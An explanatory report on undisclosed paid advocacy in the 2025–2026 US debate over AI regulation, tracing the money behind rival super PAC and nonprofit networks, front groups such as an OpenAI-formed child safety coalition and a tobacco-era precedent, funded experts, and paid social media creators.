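# Undisclosed Paid Advocacy and the Public Debate over AI Regulation

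## What undisclosed paid advocacy is, and the fight over AI rules

Undisclosed paid advocacy is paid persuasion on a public question in which the audience is not told who paid. It can be a social media post, an opinion column, an expert report, a letter to a legislator or an advertisement. Even if the message is accurate and the person delivering it believes it, the audience lacks a fact it would want when deciding how much weight to give the message.

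Undisclosed paid advocacy is much older than the debate over artificial intelligence, but that debate has given it a new, well-funded setting. In 2025, US investors and executives who want light, uniform rules for AI set up a network of political groups. Two former members of Congress, with money from the AI company Anthropic and others, set up a rival network that wants stricter rules. Much of the networks' activity is public, since their committees buy advertisements under their own names and file financial reports. But each network also has a nonprofit that does not publish its donors, and journalists have linked unlabelled, probably paid posts to the side that wants light rules.

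### What counts as undisclosed

Open lobbying falls outside the definition because the official knows whom the lobbyist works for and the client reports the expense. The reform group Issue One used those reports to calculate that OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. Grassroots lobbying means urging the public to press officials about a law. Its sponsor is easier to conceal because the people who need to know who is paying are ordinary readers and viewers, who do not look up lobbying reports.

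Labelled advertising is paid but disclosed, because it carries a disclaimer, a notice on the message that identifies who paid for it. Activism by volunteers is not paid advocacy, even if they coordinate, share talking points or read from a script.

Grants are harder to classify. A foundation or company that openly funds an organisation and lets it decide what to publish is not buying a message. A grant becomes undisclosed paid advocacy when it pays for a particular argument, or when the recipient publicly argues for the funder's interests without naming the funder. The size of a grant therefore matters less than who controls the message and whether readers can find out.

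Two common methods are astroturfing, which makes a paid campaign look like spontaneous support from ordinary people, and the use of front groups, which appear independent but were set up or are controlled by sponsors they do not name. "Dark-money group" is a looser label for a US nonprofit, usually one organised under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, that can pay for political messages without publishing its donors. The label refers to the group's filing status and does not imply deception, as such a group may be open about which side it is on.

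Disclosure also takes two forms. A disclaimer reaches the audience, while a disclosure report goes to a public body, where journalists and opponents may read it but the audience rarely will. A campaign can therefore meet every reporting duty and still leave nearly everyone who sees its messages without knowing who paid for them. Disclosure is partial at best when an advertisement's "paid for by" line names only a group whose own funders are secret, because viewers learn which organisation placed the advertisement but not whose money it was.

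### The four links of a hidden campaign

Hidden campaigns usually involve a payer, a legal shield, an intermediary and a messenger. Concealment rarely requires anyone to lie, because each participant holds part of the information and US reporting rules cover only some of these parts.

The payer is the company, investor or other interest whose money starts the campaign. It knows the campaign's aim and how much it gave, but often not which posts or letters its money buys. A payer that gives to a political nonprofit generally does not have to announce the gift.

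The legal shield is the organisation that receives the money and runs the campaign in its own name. It can be a super PAC or a 501(c)(4) nonprofit. A super PAC is a US political committee that may spend without limit on elections but must report its donors and payments to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). A 501(c)(4) nonprofit must report some of its election spending but publishes no general list of donors. If a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC correctly reports the nonprofit as its donor, and the people who gave to the nonprofit do not appear in its reports.

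An intermediary is an agency or platform that hires and pays messengers on behalf of a sponsor. It can link its client to its messengers, but it usually files no public reports itself. It appears in public records only when a super PAC pays it directly and reports the payment.

The messenger is the person or outlet the audience sees, such as a columnist, an expert, a local organiser or a creator (someone who earns money by posting to a social media following). The messenger knows the fee and the brief, but may know nothing about the source of the money beyond the agency's name. Most messengers are not required to file anything, so a label on the message is the only disclosure they could make.

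### Leading the Future and Build American AI

Leading the Future, a super PAC, launched in August 2025. Its organisers hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had helped to unseat a crypto-sceptic senator the year before (Fortune, 2025). According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Fairshake built a very large fund and used it to punish hostile candidates and reward friendly ones in both parties.

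Four people supplied $75 million of the $75.5 million that the super PAC Leading the Future had reported raising by the end of March 2026, a total recorded in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, in August 2025 and February 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a tracking project by the independent researcher Molly White. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife, Anna Brockman, gave $12.5 million each.

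Leading the Future buys little advertising itself. It passes money to Think Big, which backs and attacks candidates in Democratic races, and to American Mission, which works in Republican ones. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reported transfers of $5 million to each in 2025, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) recorded another $10 million to each in the second quarter of 2026. A fourth committee, Building the Future, began running advertisements in favour of data centres in October. A voter who sees a Think Big advertisement cannot tell from the name that the group is connected to AI or Andreessen. The connection is public, though, because Think Big's reports list Leading the Future as a source of its money, and Leading the Future's reports list the four donors.

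Build American AI is a 501(c)(4) offshoot of Leading the Future that concentrates on laws more than candidates. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported at the group's launch that it planned to spend an eight-figure sum on advertising by the following spring to promote federal instead of state regulation of AI. It is not a front group in the strict sense, since the heads of Leading the Future announced it as their own. But it need not name its donors and has not published a list, so outsiders cannot check who pays for it.

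That gap explains a dispute over OpenAI. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) stated that the company had not given to any super PAC, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI did not direct Leading the Future or have any view into its operations. The company also condemned astroturfing. Then Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* published text messages from Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI. Leamer had written in May that four entities funded the project and that OpenAI was "just one of them", and later that "the corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt with the heads of Leading the Future, not with him. Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI replied that neither the company nor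 the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

These statements conflict less than they seem to. Leamer also wrote that Leading the Future funds Build American AI. If so, Brockman's money could reach the nonprofit without Brockman donating to it, and Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for its president. This reading is an inference. The only evidence for the other possibility, a direct gift from the company, is Leamer's messages, and both organisations deny the gift. A donor list for Build American AI would settle the matter, but the law does not require one. The denial of influence is weaker than the denial of payment, because OpenAI concedes that Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, gave advice when the network was forming. It maintains that Lehane has no current role.

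Palantir, the data-analysis company, is linked to the network in a similar way. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) described the network's donors as including leaders of OpenAI and Palantir, and NOTUS reported that Leading the Future had named the investor Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, as a backer. Neither OpenAI nor Palantir appears in Transformer's list of the super PAC's largest donors to the end of March. A founder's donation does not necessarily reflect the company's wishes, and the same is true of donations by Anthropic executives to the other side.

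The evidence about intermediaries is an allegation. In May 2026 Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter election-finance rules, complained to the FEC that the super PACs Think Big and American Mission had hidden their real suppliers behind shell companies. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), the complaint says that more than 90% of the two committees' spending, over $10 million in the early months of 2026, went to two Delaware corporations. Both corporations registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses. If the complaint is right, the super PACs' reports show the payments but not which firms made the advertisements and sent the messages.

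Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found more than 80 X accounts that had probably been paid to promote articles friendly to the industry, apparently through a marketing company called Urban Legend. One post carried an advertising label and named Build American AI, but most had no label. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against the companies it covers, and it describes the payments only as "likely".

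### Public First, the rival network

Public First was a response to Leading the Future and copied its use of separate groups for each party. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), is at the top. Its founders are two former House members, Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican. Three super PACs are below it: Public First, which is bipartisan; Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats; and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans.

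The best-known donor is Anthropic, which announced its own gifts. In a July 2026 post, Anthropic (2026) described a second $20 million donation to Public First Action, for a total of $40 million, on the condition that none of it goes to influencing an election. The company's staff have given to the super PACs as individuals, without that condition. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million to Public First, which may spend it for or against candidates. Donors who list Anthropic as their employer supplied about $3.15 million of the $4.91 million that Public First had raised by the end of September, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*.

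The timing of those gifts shows that even a complete disclosure report can come too late for voters. Public First received $3.4 million between April and June, according to its quarterly report (FEC, 2026). Several of the largest cheques came in the second week of June, and on June 12 Public First sent $2 million on to Jobs and Democracy PAC. That PAC was spending heavily in a Manhattan congressional primary to support Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Voters went to the polls on June 23, but the donors' names did not come out until mid-July.

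Most of the network's election money is harder to trace. Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised $20.7 million by the end of September, about $15.4 million of it from the nonprofit Public First Action, according to Transformer's figures. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* shows the nonprofit providing about $7.9 million of that PAC's $8.4 million. Public First Action also gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC. Excluding transfers among the three super PACs, it provided roughly $24 million of their $30 million, or about four fifths. For that share, the reports correctly list a nonprofit as the source, and readers cannot use them to trace the money further.

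If Public First Action has respected Anthropic's condition, the $24 million came from others. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) dates the $80 million total to June 30, before Anthropic's second gift, so at least three quarters of it came from donors other than the company. Citation Needed's *Public First* reports that their identities are not public. The condition also restricts the group less than it appears to, because a gift that pays for public education lets the group put more of its unrestricted money into elections. FEC's *PUBLIC FIRST ACTION INC* lists the nonprofit as a filer of electioneering communications, meaning certain broadcast advertisements that mention candidates close to an election, and not as a political committee with regular donor reports.

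| Group | Legal form | Known sources of money | Can the public see the original donors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Super PAC | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans, almost entirely | Yes |
| Think Big, American Mission | Super PACs | Mainly Leading the Future | Yes, by following the transfers |
| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) | Leading the Future, according to its director | No |
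| Public First Action | 501(c)(4) | Anthropic, $40 million; others unnamed | Only Anthropic, which announced its gifts |
| Public First | Super PAC | Mainly Anthropic staff | Mostly |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Super PAC | About three quarters from Public First Action | Mostly not |
| Defending Our Values | Super PAC | Over nine tenths from Public First Action | Mostly not |

The industry network's election spending is easier to trace than that of the network campaigning for transparency rules. Its issue campaigns are slightly harder to trace, because Anthropic voluntarily disclosed its gifts and no donor to Build American AI has done the same. Neither nonprofit publishes a full list of its donors.

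Donors outside the two networks are also spending. Michigan Public reported that Meta is funding super PACs in Texas and California, and that the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen set up a committee that spent nearly $2 million to support Bores.

### What the $180 million counts

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (September 29, 2026) gives the broadest total, over $180 million. It counts contributions from AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and from individuals such as Sam Altman, Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz to super PACs and dark-money groups with ties to the industry ahead of the 2026 midterm elections.

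The figure measures donations rather than spending, and excludes lobbying expenses. It combines both camps, including Anthropic's money for stricter rules and Andreessen's money against them. It is not an estimate of undisclosed advocacy, since much of the money is in super PACs, whose donors are public. For the nonprofits it can only be a minimum, because it cannot include gifts that nobody has revealed. Campaign Legal Center names OpenAI as a donor, although the company said in June that it had not donated to any super PAC. Both could be true if Campaign Legal Center attributes executives' gifts to the company, or counts gifts to other kinds of groups or gifts made after June, but its sentence giving the total does not make this clear.

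The groups themselves claim higher totals. In Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), Leading the Future put the total for itself and its affiliates at more than $140 million, whereas Citation Needed counts $80.8 million in reported receipts for Leading the Future's super PACs over the whole election cycle. The difference of about $60 million could be money held by Build American AI, pledges that donors had not yet paid, or both. In July, CNBC (2026) arrived at more than $200 million using totals that the two networks supplied. The reported spending is smaller and better documented. Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. The industry side's largest bet of the general election, on a Senate seat in South Carolina, lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

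### What the two sides are fighting over

The central issue is preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. Fortune reported that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported the idea. The Senate removed the ban after opposition from both parties. Leading the Future launched that August. It and Build American AI later spent $10 million on a campaign for preemption, according to Transformer.

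Supporters of preemption argue that developers sell one product to the whole country and cannot sensibly follow fifty sets of rules. An early advertisement against Bores warned of a "chaotic patchwork" that would crush innovation. Opponents reply that Congress has no comparable rules to replace the state ones, so preemption would in practice mean no rules. Anthropic described its first gift as support for a group that resists federal attempts to freeze state laws without adequate federal safeguards. Both sides accept that a national standard is desirable, but they disagree more about what it must contain before it overrides state laws.

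Three state laws are at stake. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and sets a 15-day limit for reporting serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which Bores sponsored, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has already opened registration. The act applies to frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July, also takes effect in 2027. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

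Companies fought these laws but also openly shaped them. Lehane told Politico that, with Congress deadlocked, OpenAI was pursuing "reverse federalism," getting large states to pass matching laws that together amount to a national standard. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* also quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, who accused OpenAI of weakening the California and New York laws but was pleasantly surprised that it backed Illinois's audits. California Governor Newsom's office denied that any one company had engineered its decisions. All of this was lobbying under a company's own name, so critics knew who was behind it and could contest it.

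The industry's network also changed its position. In late May 2026 Build American AI supported the Illinois bill but objected to its handling of audits. Gizmodo reported that the group feared the audits could become political. Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act after its affiliates had spent millions against the law's sponsor. Transformer pointed out that these shifts followed OpenAI's own, while Andreessen Horowitz continued to oppose state-level rules. The sequence suggests the groups may have been following instructions, but they might have changed course on their own in response to the same polls and votes.

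Congress has made less progress. Michigan Public found in June that federal legislation had stalled because members still disagreed over how to approach the subject. By autumn, the debate had turned to specific proposals. The Next Web (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported on a draft that Anthropic had circulated privately on Capitol Hill until Politico published it in October. The draft would have let the government block a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and safety advocates judged it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic was the main corporate backer of the network opposing such preemption. Anthropic conceded that the preemption wording was imprecise and promised to rewrite it. By then, the main super PAC supporting preemption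 had endorsed a state law.

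## Front groups and funded experts

People can tell which side Build American AI is on even though they cannot see its donors. A front group hides both its donors and its allegiance. Its audience sees parents, taxpayers or small businesses and has no reason to suspect that a company with money at stake set up the group. Companies can get a similar benefit by paying experts, think tanks and opinion writers who argue their case without disclosing the payment.

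Companies use front groups and funded experts because people discount arguments from anyone who stands to gain. Apollonio and Bero (2007) point out in *Industry Front Groups* that political decision makers give little weight to openly self-interested organisations such as "smokers' rights" groups. Companies with worse reputations gain more by speaking through someone else.

### How a front group is built

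A front group's organisers start by choosing a name that signals a value most people share, such as small government or child safety, and does not mention the company or its product. This lets a cigarette maker present its objection to smoking rules as an objection to regulation in general, and an AI company present its preferred law as a child safety campaign. Many of the people who later join care about the wider cause, which makes the group harder to dismiss.

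Then they recruit existing organisations as members, which is quicker than building a membership from nothing and lends the group each organisation's reputation. A public relations firm usually makes the approach. It asks for something small, such as a name on a website or support for a short list of principles that few people would refuse. The invitation describes the cause but omits the founder or names it only in small print. The firm does not have to lie, because most recipients will assume the request comes from a group like their own.

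The organisers of a front group can show reporters and legislators a list of independent supporters. Lobbyists can attend meetings on behalf of the coalition, so a legislator who would be wary of the company behind it hears what sounds like broad agreement. Some campaigns forge letters from constituents, but a front group doesn't need to because its members are real.

Those members are also its weak point, because any of them can resign or call a reporter if they learn who is in charge. The method therefore suits short campaigns that end before anyone looks closely.

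### Get Government Off Our Back

The tobacco industry's own files show the method most clearly. More than 40 million pages of them became public after 46 state attorneys general settled with the major US cigarette companies. Apollonio and Bero used about 200 documents from 1993 to 1997 to reconstruct one campaign.

In February 1994 the Food and Drug Administration announced that it intended to regulate tobacco as a drug. Two months later the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, proposed a rule on indoor air in workplaces where smoking was allowed. RJ Reynolds, one of the largest cigarette makers, responded in June with newspaper advertisements in which a smoker said he wanted government off his back. In October the public relations firm Mongoven, Biscoe and Duchin proposed a coalition named with almost the same phrase, Get Government Off Our Back. RJ Reynolds paid for the coalition through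 the firm and never appeared publicly as a sponsor.

The first press release, in North Carolina, listed 11 members, six of them from the tobacco trade, so an attentive reader could have guessed whose interests were involved. By early 1995 the organisers had replaced that list with a national one of 39 names, nearly all of them business or ideological groups with no visible link to cigarettes, such as Americans for Tax Reform, the National Rifle Association and the Seniors Coalition. At least 18 had received tobacco money, and three more had grown out of groups that had. Apollonio and Bero conclude that many members were paid to take part, but acknowledge that information about the payments is limited. Some of these groups would probably have opposed new regulation anyway, and a few organisations asked to join without being invited.

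The organisers described the coalition as a grassroots movement defending small firms against big ones, which supposedly welcomed regulation because it wiped out their smaller competitors. They named March 1995 "Regulatory Revolt Month" and held rallies in 12 states. RJ Reynolds lobbyists used the rallies to meet state legislators, who may not have realised they were talking to the tobacco industry. The company also sent coalition allies in place of its own lobbyists to argue against cigarette taxes and clean indoor air laws. The coalition claimed to oppose all excessive regulation but concentrated on rules against smoking indoors.

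Its effect on Congress is hard to establish. The coalition's resolution called for an end to needless regulation, and in February 1995 the House passed a freeze on new federal rules in nearly the same words. But House Republicans had published their Contract with America, the platform behind the freeze, shortly before the coalition's first press release, so the coalition may have borrowed from them. The rallies came after the House vote, and the Senate did not adopt the freeze.

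OSHA received more than 115,000 comments on its proposed rule, most of which the tobacco industry had solicited, and withdrew the proposal in December 2001. The FDA issued its final rule in 1996, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 2000, holding that Congress had not given the agency authority over tobacco. Congress granted that authority in 2009. Apollonio and Bero credit the coalition with helping to derail both rules, but they concede that company files cannot settle how much it mattered. The files are much stronger evidence of the deception than of its success, and the group no longer appeared in RJ Reynolds's external relations files by the beginning of 1996.

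### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

The closest AI parallel is a California dispute over chatbots and children. In 2025 Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, sponsored AB 1064. The bill would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual exchanges. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in October, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense Media and OpenAI then proposed competing ballot measures.

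On January 9, 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their two measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which would have required age checks, parental controls and independent safety audits. Common Sense Media (2026) announced that it had written the measure and welcomed OpenAI's full support. Lehane was open about why OpenAI wanted this partner, telling KQED that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents.

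OpenAI's support for the measure was therefore public, but its role in the organisation that gathered support for it was much less so. Three OpenAI lawyers had formed a political committee, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, on January 8. This and most other details come from an April 1 report by the San Francisco Standard, a local news outlet. *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit* (Zukas, 2026), published on the blog of a company that sells privacy software, summarises the report in detail. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* and articles in other outlets also relied on the Standard, so the coverage rests on one investigation.

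The Standard described the coalition as "entirely funded" by OpenAI. The company had pledged $10 million to promote the act, a figure Gizmodo attributed to a January report in the *Wall Street Journal*. It is unclear how much of that money reached the coalition.

In February the coalition's representatives emailed child safety groups to ask for their support, describing the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only in the legally required fine print of an attached flyer. By March the public affairs firms that sent the emails were asking groups to endorse "core policy principles for AI child safety" instead of a ballot measure. These messages no longer included the fine print, and they did not mention OpenAI in the body either. When the coalition launched publicly on March 17, neither its homepage nor its membership page named the company.

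The coalition listed 14 member organisations when it launched. Two resigned after learning of OpenAI's involvement, and a third told the Standard that it first heard of the connection when the reporter called. One nonprofit leader, whom the Standard did not name, did not call the emails lies but described them as "pretty misleading". Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, discovered the link before joining and declined. Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed* that Golin did not want OpenAI writing its own rules for how it deals with children.

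The coalition's emails also named the offices of California Assembly members as collaborators. Those members told the Standard that they had not spoken to the coalition about any bill, and one office did not know who belonged to it. A group that cites lawmakers when recruiting members, and then cites those members when lobbying lawmakers, can make its support look wider to both. News coverage gave some of the public the same impression. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* relays an NBC Bay Area report that OpenAI was "joining forces with" the coalition, as if the two had begun separately.

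Tom Lyon, who studies companies' influence on politics at the University of Michigan, reviewed the group's website for the Standard and judged that it met the "classic definition of astroturfing". Based on the facts the Standard reported, the group was also a front group when it launched, because OpenAI's lawyers had created it and its website did not name the company. OpenAI hid its role less thoroughly than RJ Reynolds had. It had publicly backed the act two months earlier, and the February flyer carried its name. A reporter made the connection in weeks, while exposing RJ Reynolds's role took a decade and a court settlement.

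A further accusation has weaker support. Zukas and Gizmodo both note that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also heads a company that sells identity checks, and they suggest that mandatory age checks would create customers for it. Neither offers evidence that his interest in that company shaped the measure. Common Sense Media, which wrote the text, had supported an age verification mandate before it worked with OpenAI.

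OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's questions about the coalition. In an August letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2026) cited its "leadership on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act" as part of its record on youth safety but did not mention the coalition. By then the company had published its June statement condemning astroturfing. Common Sense Media discussed the measure itself, calling it the strongest youth AI safety proposal in the country.

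Other child safety groups disagreed about the measure before they knew who ran the coalition. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California objected in a letter to lawmakers that it protected children only from narrowly defined "severe harms" and so shielded companies from liability for emotional distress. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* also reported concern that the Legislature would need a two-thirds vote to change a law passed by voters. In March the privacy group EPIC (2026) and others asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure completely, partly because it would have limited families' ability to sue.

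OpenAI and Common Sense Media halted the measure, and the argument moved to the Legislature. Common Sense Media's *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026) praised the legislators' new bill on March 26, nine days after the coalition's debut. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), that bill and a parallel one sought to build on the abandoned measure's framework. They kept its age checks, risk assessments and audits, but departed from it where critics had pressed hardest. The version before the committee in July covered severe psychological harm and let injured minors and their parents sue for damages, including punitive damages.

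The committee listed Common Sense Media as a supporter of the bill, but not OpenAI or the coalition. The trade associations it listed either opposed the bill or wanted amendments. OpenAI strongly supported the bill in the August letter, after the committee stage. Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law limits minors' time with chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

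OpenAI thus ended up supporting a law that shares much of its structure with the measure it had backed. The coalition probably contributed little to this outcome. The framework reached legislators through a ballot measure that both sponsors had announced under their own names, and no lawmaker is known to have relied on the coalition's list of members. The main documented harm was to the groups that lent their names without knowing whom they were helping.

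### Experts, think tanks and opinion articles

A company can build an organisation to lend it credibility or borrow credibility from people and groups that already exist, and RJ Reynolds did both. Several members of its coalition, Get Government Off Our Back, were think tanks with tobacco funding, including the Heartland Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute. By August 1995, people affiliated with the coalition were signing opinion articles that RJ Reynolds had written. A reader of such an article sees an independent author, and the newspaper's editor may too.

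Scientific reviews can serve the purpose even better, because officials and other researchers cite them for years. *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz, 2016) traces one example through internal documents. In 1965 the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade group, commissioned Harvard nutritionists to review the evidence on diet and heart disease for $6,500, or nearly $50,000 in 2016 money. The foundation set the review's objective, supplied articles for it and received drafts. In the review, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 1967, the nutritionists blamed fat and cholesterol, played down the evidence against sugar, and did not disclose the foundation's money or role.

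The episode is well documented, but what it proves is disputed. *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?* (Johns and Oppenheimer, 2018) argues that the Harvard researchers already doubted the case against sugar and that journals at the time did not expect authors to disclose such funding. On that reading, the foundation paid scientists who already agreed with it to publish their view in a prominent place.

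Barnes and Bero measured the link between funding and conclusions in a 1998 study of 106 reviews on the health effects of passive smoking. Authors with tobacco industry ties wrote 31 of the reviews, 29 of which concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 reached that conclusion. The gap remained after Barnes and Bero controlled for each review's quality, topic, year of publication and peer-review status.

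This correlation fits two explanations. Money may have shifted the authors' judgement, or the industry may have chosen authors who already agreed with it. The distinction matters for deciding whether an individual expert is honest, but it matters less to readers, because a funder that only picks experts who agree with it still changes the balance of what readers see. In either case, the funder's name is useful evidence about why a review exists, and readers who don't know it will overestimate how much independent support the conclusion has.

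### Industry money in AI research

Industry funding of AI research is widespread and mostly open. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) examined computer science professors at four leading North American universities and found that, among those whose funding sources could be established, more than half had taken money directly from large technology companies. Unlike Barnes and Bero's work on passive smoking, it did not compare the positions of researchers who took industry money with those of researchers who did not.

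OpenAI's funding of research on AI's harms has attracted suspicion even though the grants are public. In a critique published by UC Riverside (2025), scientists who study developmental psychology and AI called one of the company's grant programmes a fig leaf. They also objected that OpenAI was taking advice on mental health from credible scientists behind closed doors. The second complaint is more relevant to undisclosed advocacy, since outsiders can find out about a grant but cannot learn what a private adviser told the company or whether it listened. In November 2026 OpenAI announced another $2 million, this time for a research network on AI and children, in *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*.

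Common Sense Media has also taken industry money. It names Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest among the funders of its Youth AI Safety Institute, and says the institute keeps complete editorial control over what it publishes. Because of this disclosure and the stated rule on control, the funding does not count as undisclosed paid advocacy. A sceptic could still ask whether an institute that evaluates chatbots can be hard on the companies that fund it, though Common Sense Media had published critical assessments of ChatGPT and Claude before the institute existed.

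A university or institute may list its funders on its website, but this disclosure is often not repeated when its researchers testify at a hearing, speak to a reporter or write for a newspaper. An audience can therefore be unaware of an expert's funding even though it is public and no one meant to hide it.

### The dispute over philanthropic funding

Critics of AI safety work make a similar charge against philanthropists. In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described more than a dozen AI fellows whom the Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress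 towards speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also feared that rules meant to prevent catastrophes, such as licences for advanced models, would protect the leading companies from new competitors.

Supporters of the fellowships reply that nothing about them is secret. Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, and the offices that take fellows know where they come from, choose whom to accept and supervise the work. Congress also has few technical staff, so without outside fellows its members would depend more on company lobbyists. Critics can point to a financial interest because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, but he and Tuna have also pledged to give away most of their fortune.

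The industry pays for staff in the same way. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund another group of congressional AI fellows through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Any objection in principle to one programme applies to both. Neither conceals its funders from the offices involved, so neither is a front group, although a voter reading a bill would not know that an outside-funded fellow had helped draft it. The stronger criticism is that a funder can shift the advice Congress receives without giving instructions, by training and placing only people who share its priorities, much as a trade group can by choosing which scientists to pay. Nobody appears to have measured whether this has happened in AI policy.

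OpenAI has made the more pointed accusation that its competitors fund some of its nonprofit critics. In 2025 it subpoenaed Encode, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) and other small groups that had opposed its move towards a for-profit structure. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI lawyer, who wanted "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations" and wanted to know whether their backers held stakes in rival companies. It is reasonable to ask any advocacy group who funds it, but a few months later OpenAI's own coalition did not answer that question on its website.

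The public evidence is thin. One of OpenAI's grounds for suspecting a link to Elon Musk was that CANI's chair lived in a house owned by Tesla Place, LLC. The elderly couple who own the house explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street. Nathan Calvin of Encode said that OpenAI seemed unable to believe that people might simply care about the issue. According to The Decoder, the groups OpenAI targeted deny any ties to Musk or Meta. Outsiders cannot fully check those denials without complete donor lists.

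## Paid social media creators

Sponsors hire experts for their credentials, but they hire creators for the trust of followers who have watched them cook, parent or argue about politics for years. *Political Relational Influencers* (Goodwin, Joseff and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 18 people in and around the US creator business, including marketing executives, strategists and creators. It describes political creators as people who seem like friends to their audiences. Followers who take a post as a friend's opinion have little reason to wonder whether a sponsor paid for it.

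### How a creator campaign runs

The sponsor first chooses an audience and a message. A marketing agency turns these into a brief, with talking points and often sample lines, and looks for creators to deliver it. According to Goodwin and colleagues, firms draw up profiles of the ideal creator and search databases that record each creator's gender, age range, location, follower count and usual topics. One strategy group had built a database of several hundred thousand creators. The agency may write to the creators it picks or post the job on a platform where creators bid for it.

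The agency and the creator then agree on a fee, which can be per post, per month, or per click or sign-up. Some sponsors insist on approving a video before it goes up, which causes friction because campaign managers like control, but a video that sounds scripted loses the quality they were paying for. Once the post is up, the agency measures how people respond to it and sometimes monitors how online discussion of the issue changes. It adds the results to its database and uses them to choose creators for the next job.

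The sponsor's name can be lost at several of these steps, and sometimes even the agency cannot find out where the money comes from. One executive told Goodwin and colleagues about a representative of the Turkish government who wanted American creators to support President Erdoğan but would not reveal the source of the funds. The executive refused the job and did not know whether another firm had taken it. *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026) reports that Kremlin-linked money reached American political creators through a US content company. The article summarises *Paid to Post*, a study of the industry by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights nonprofit.

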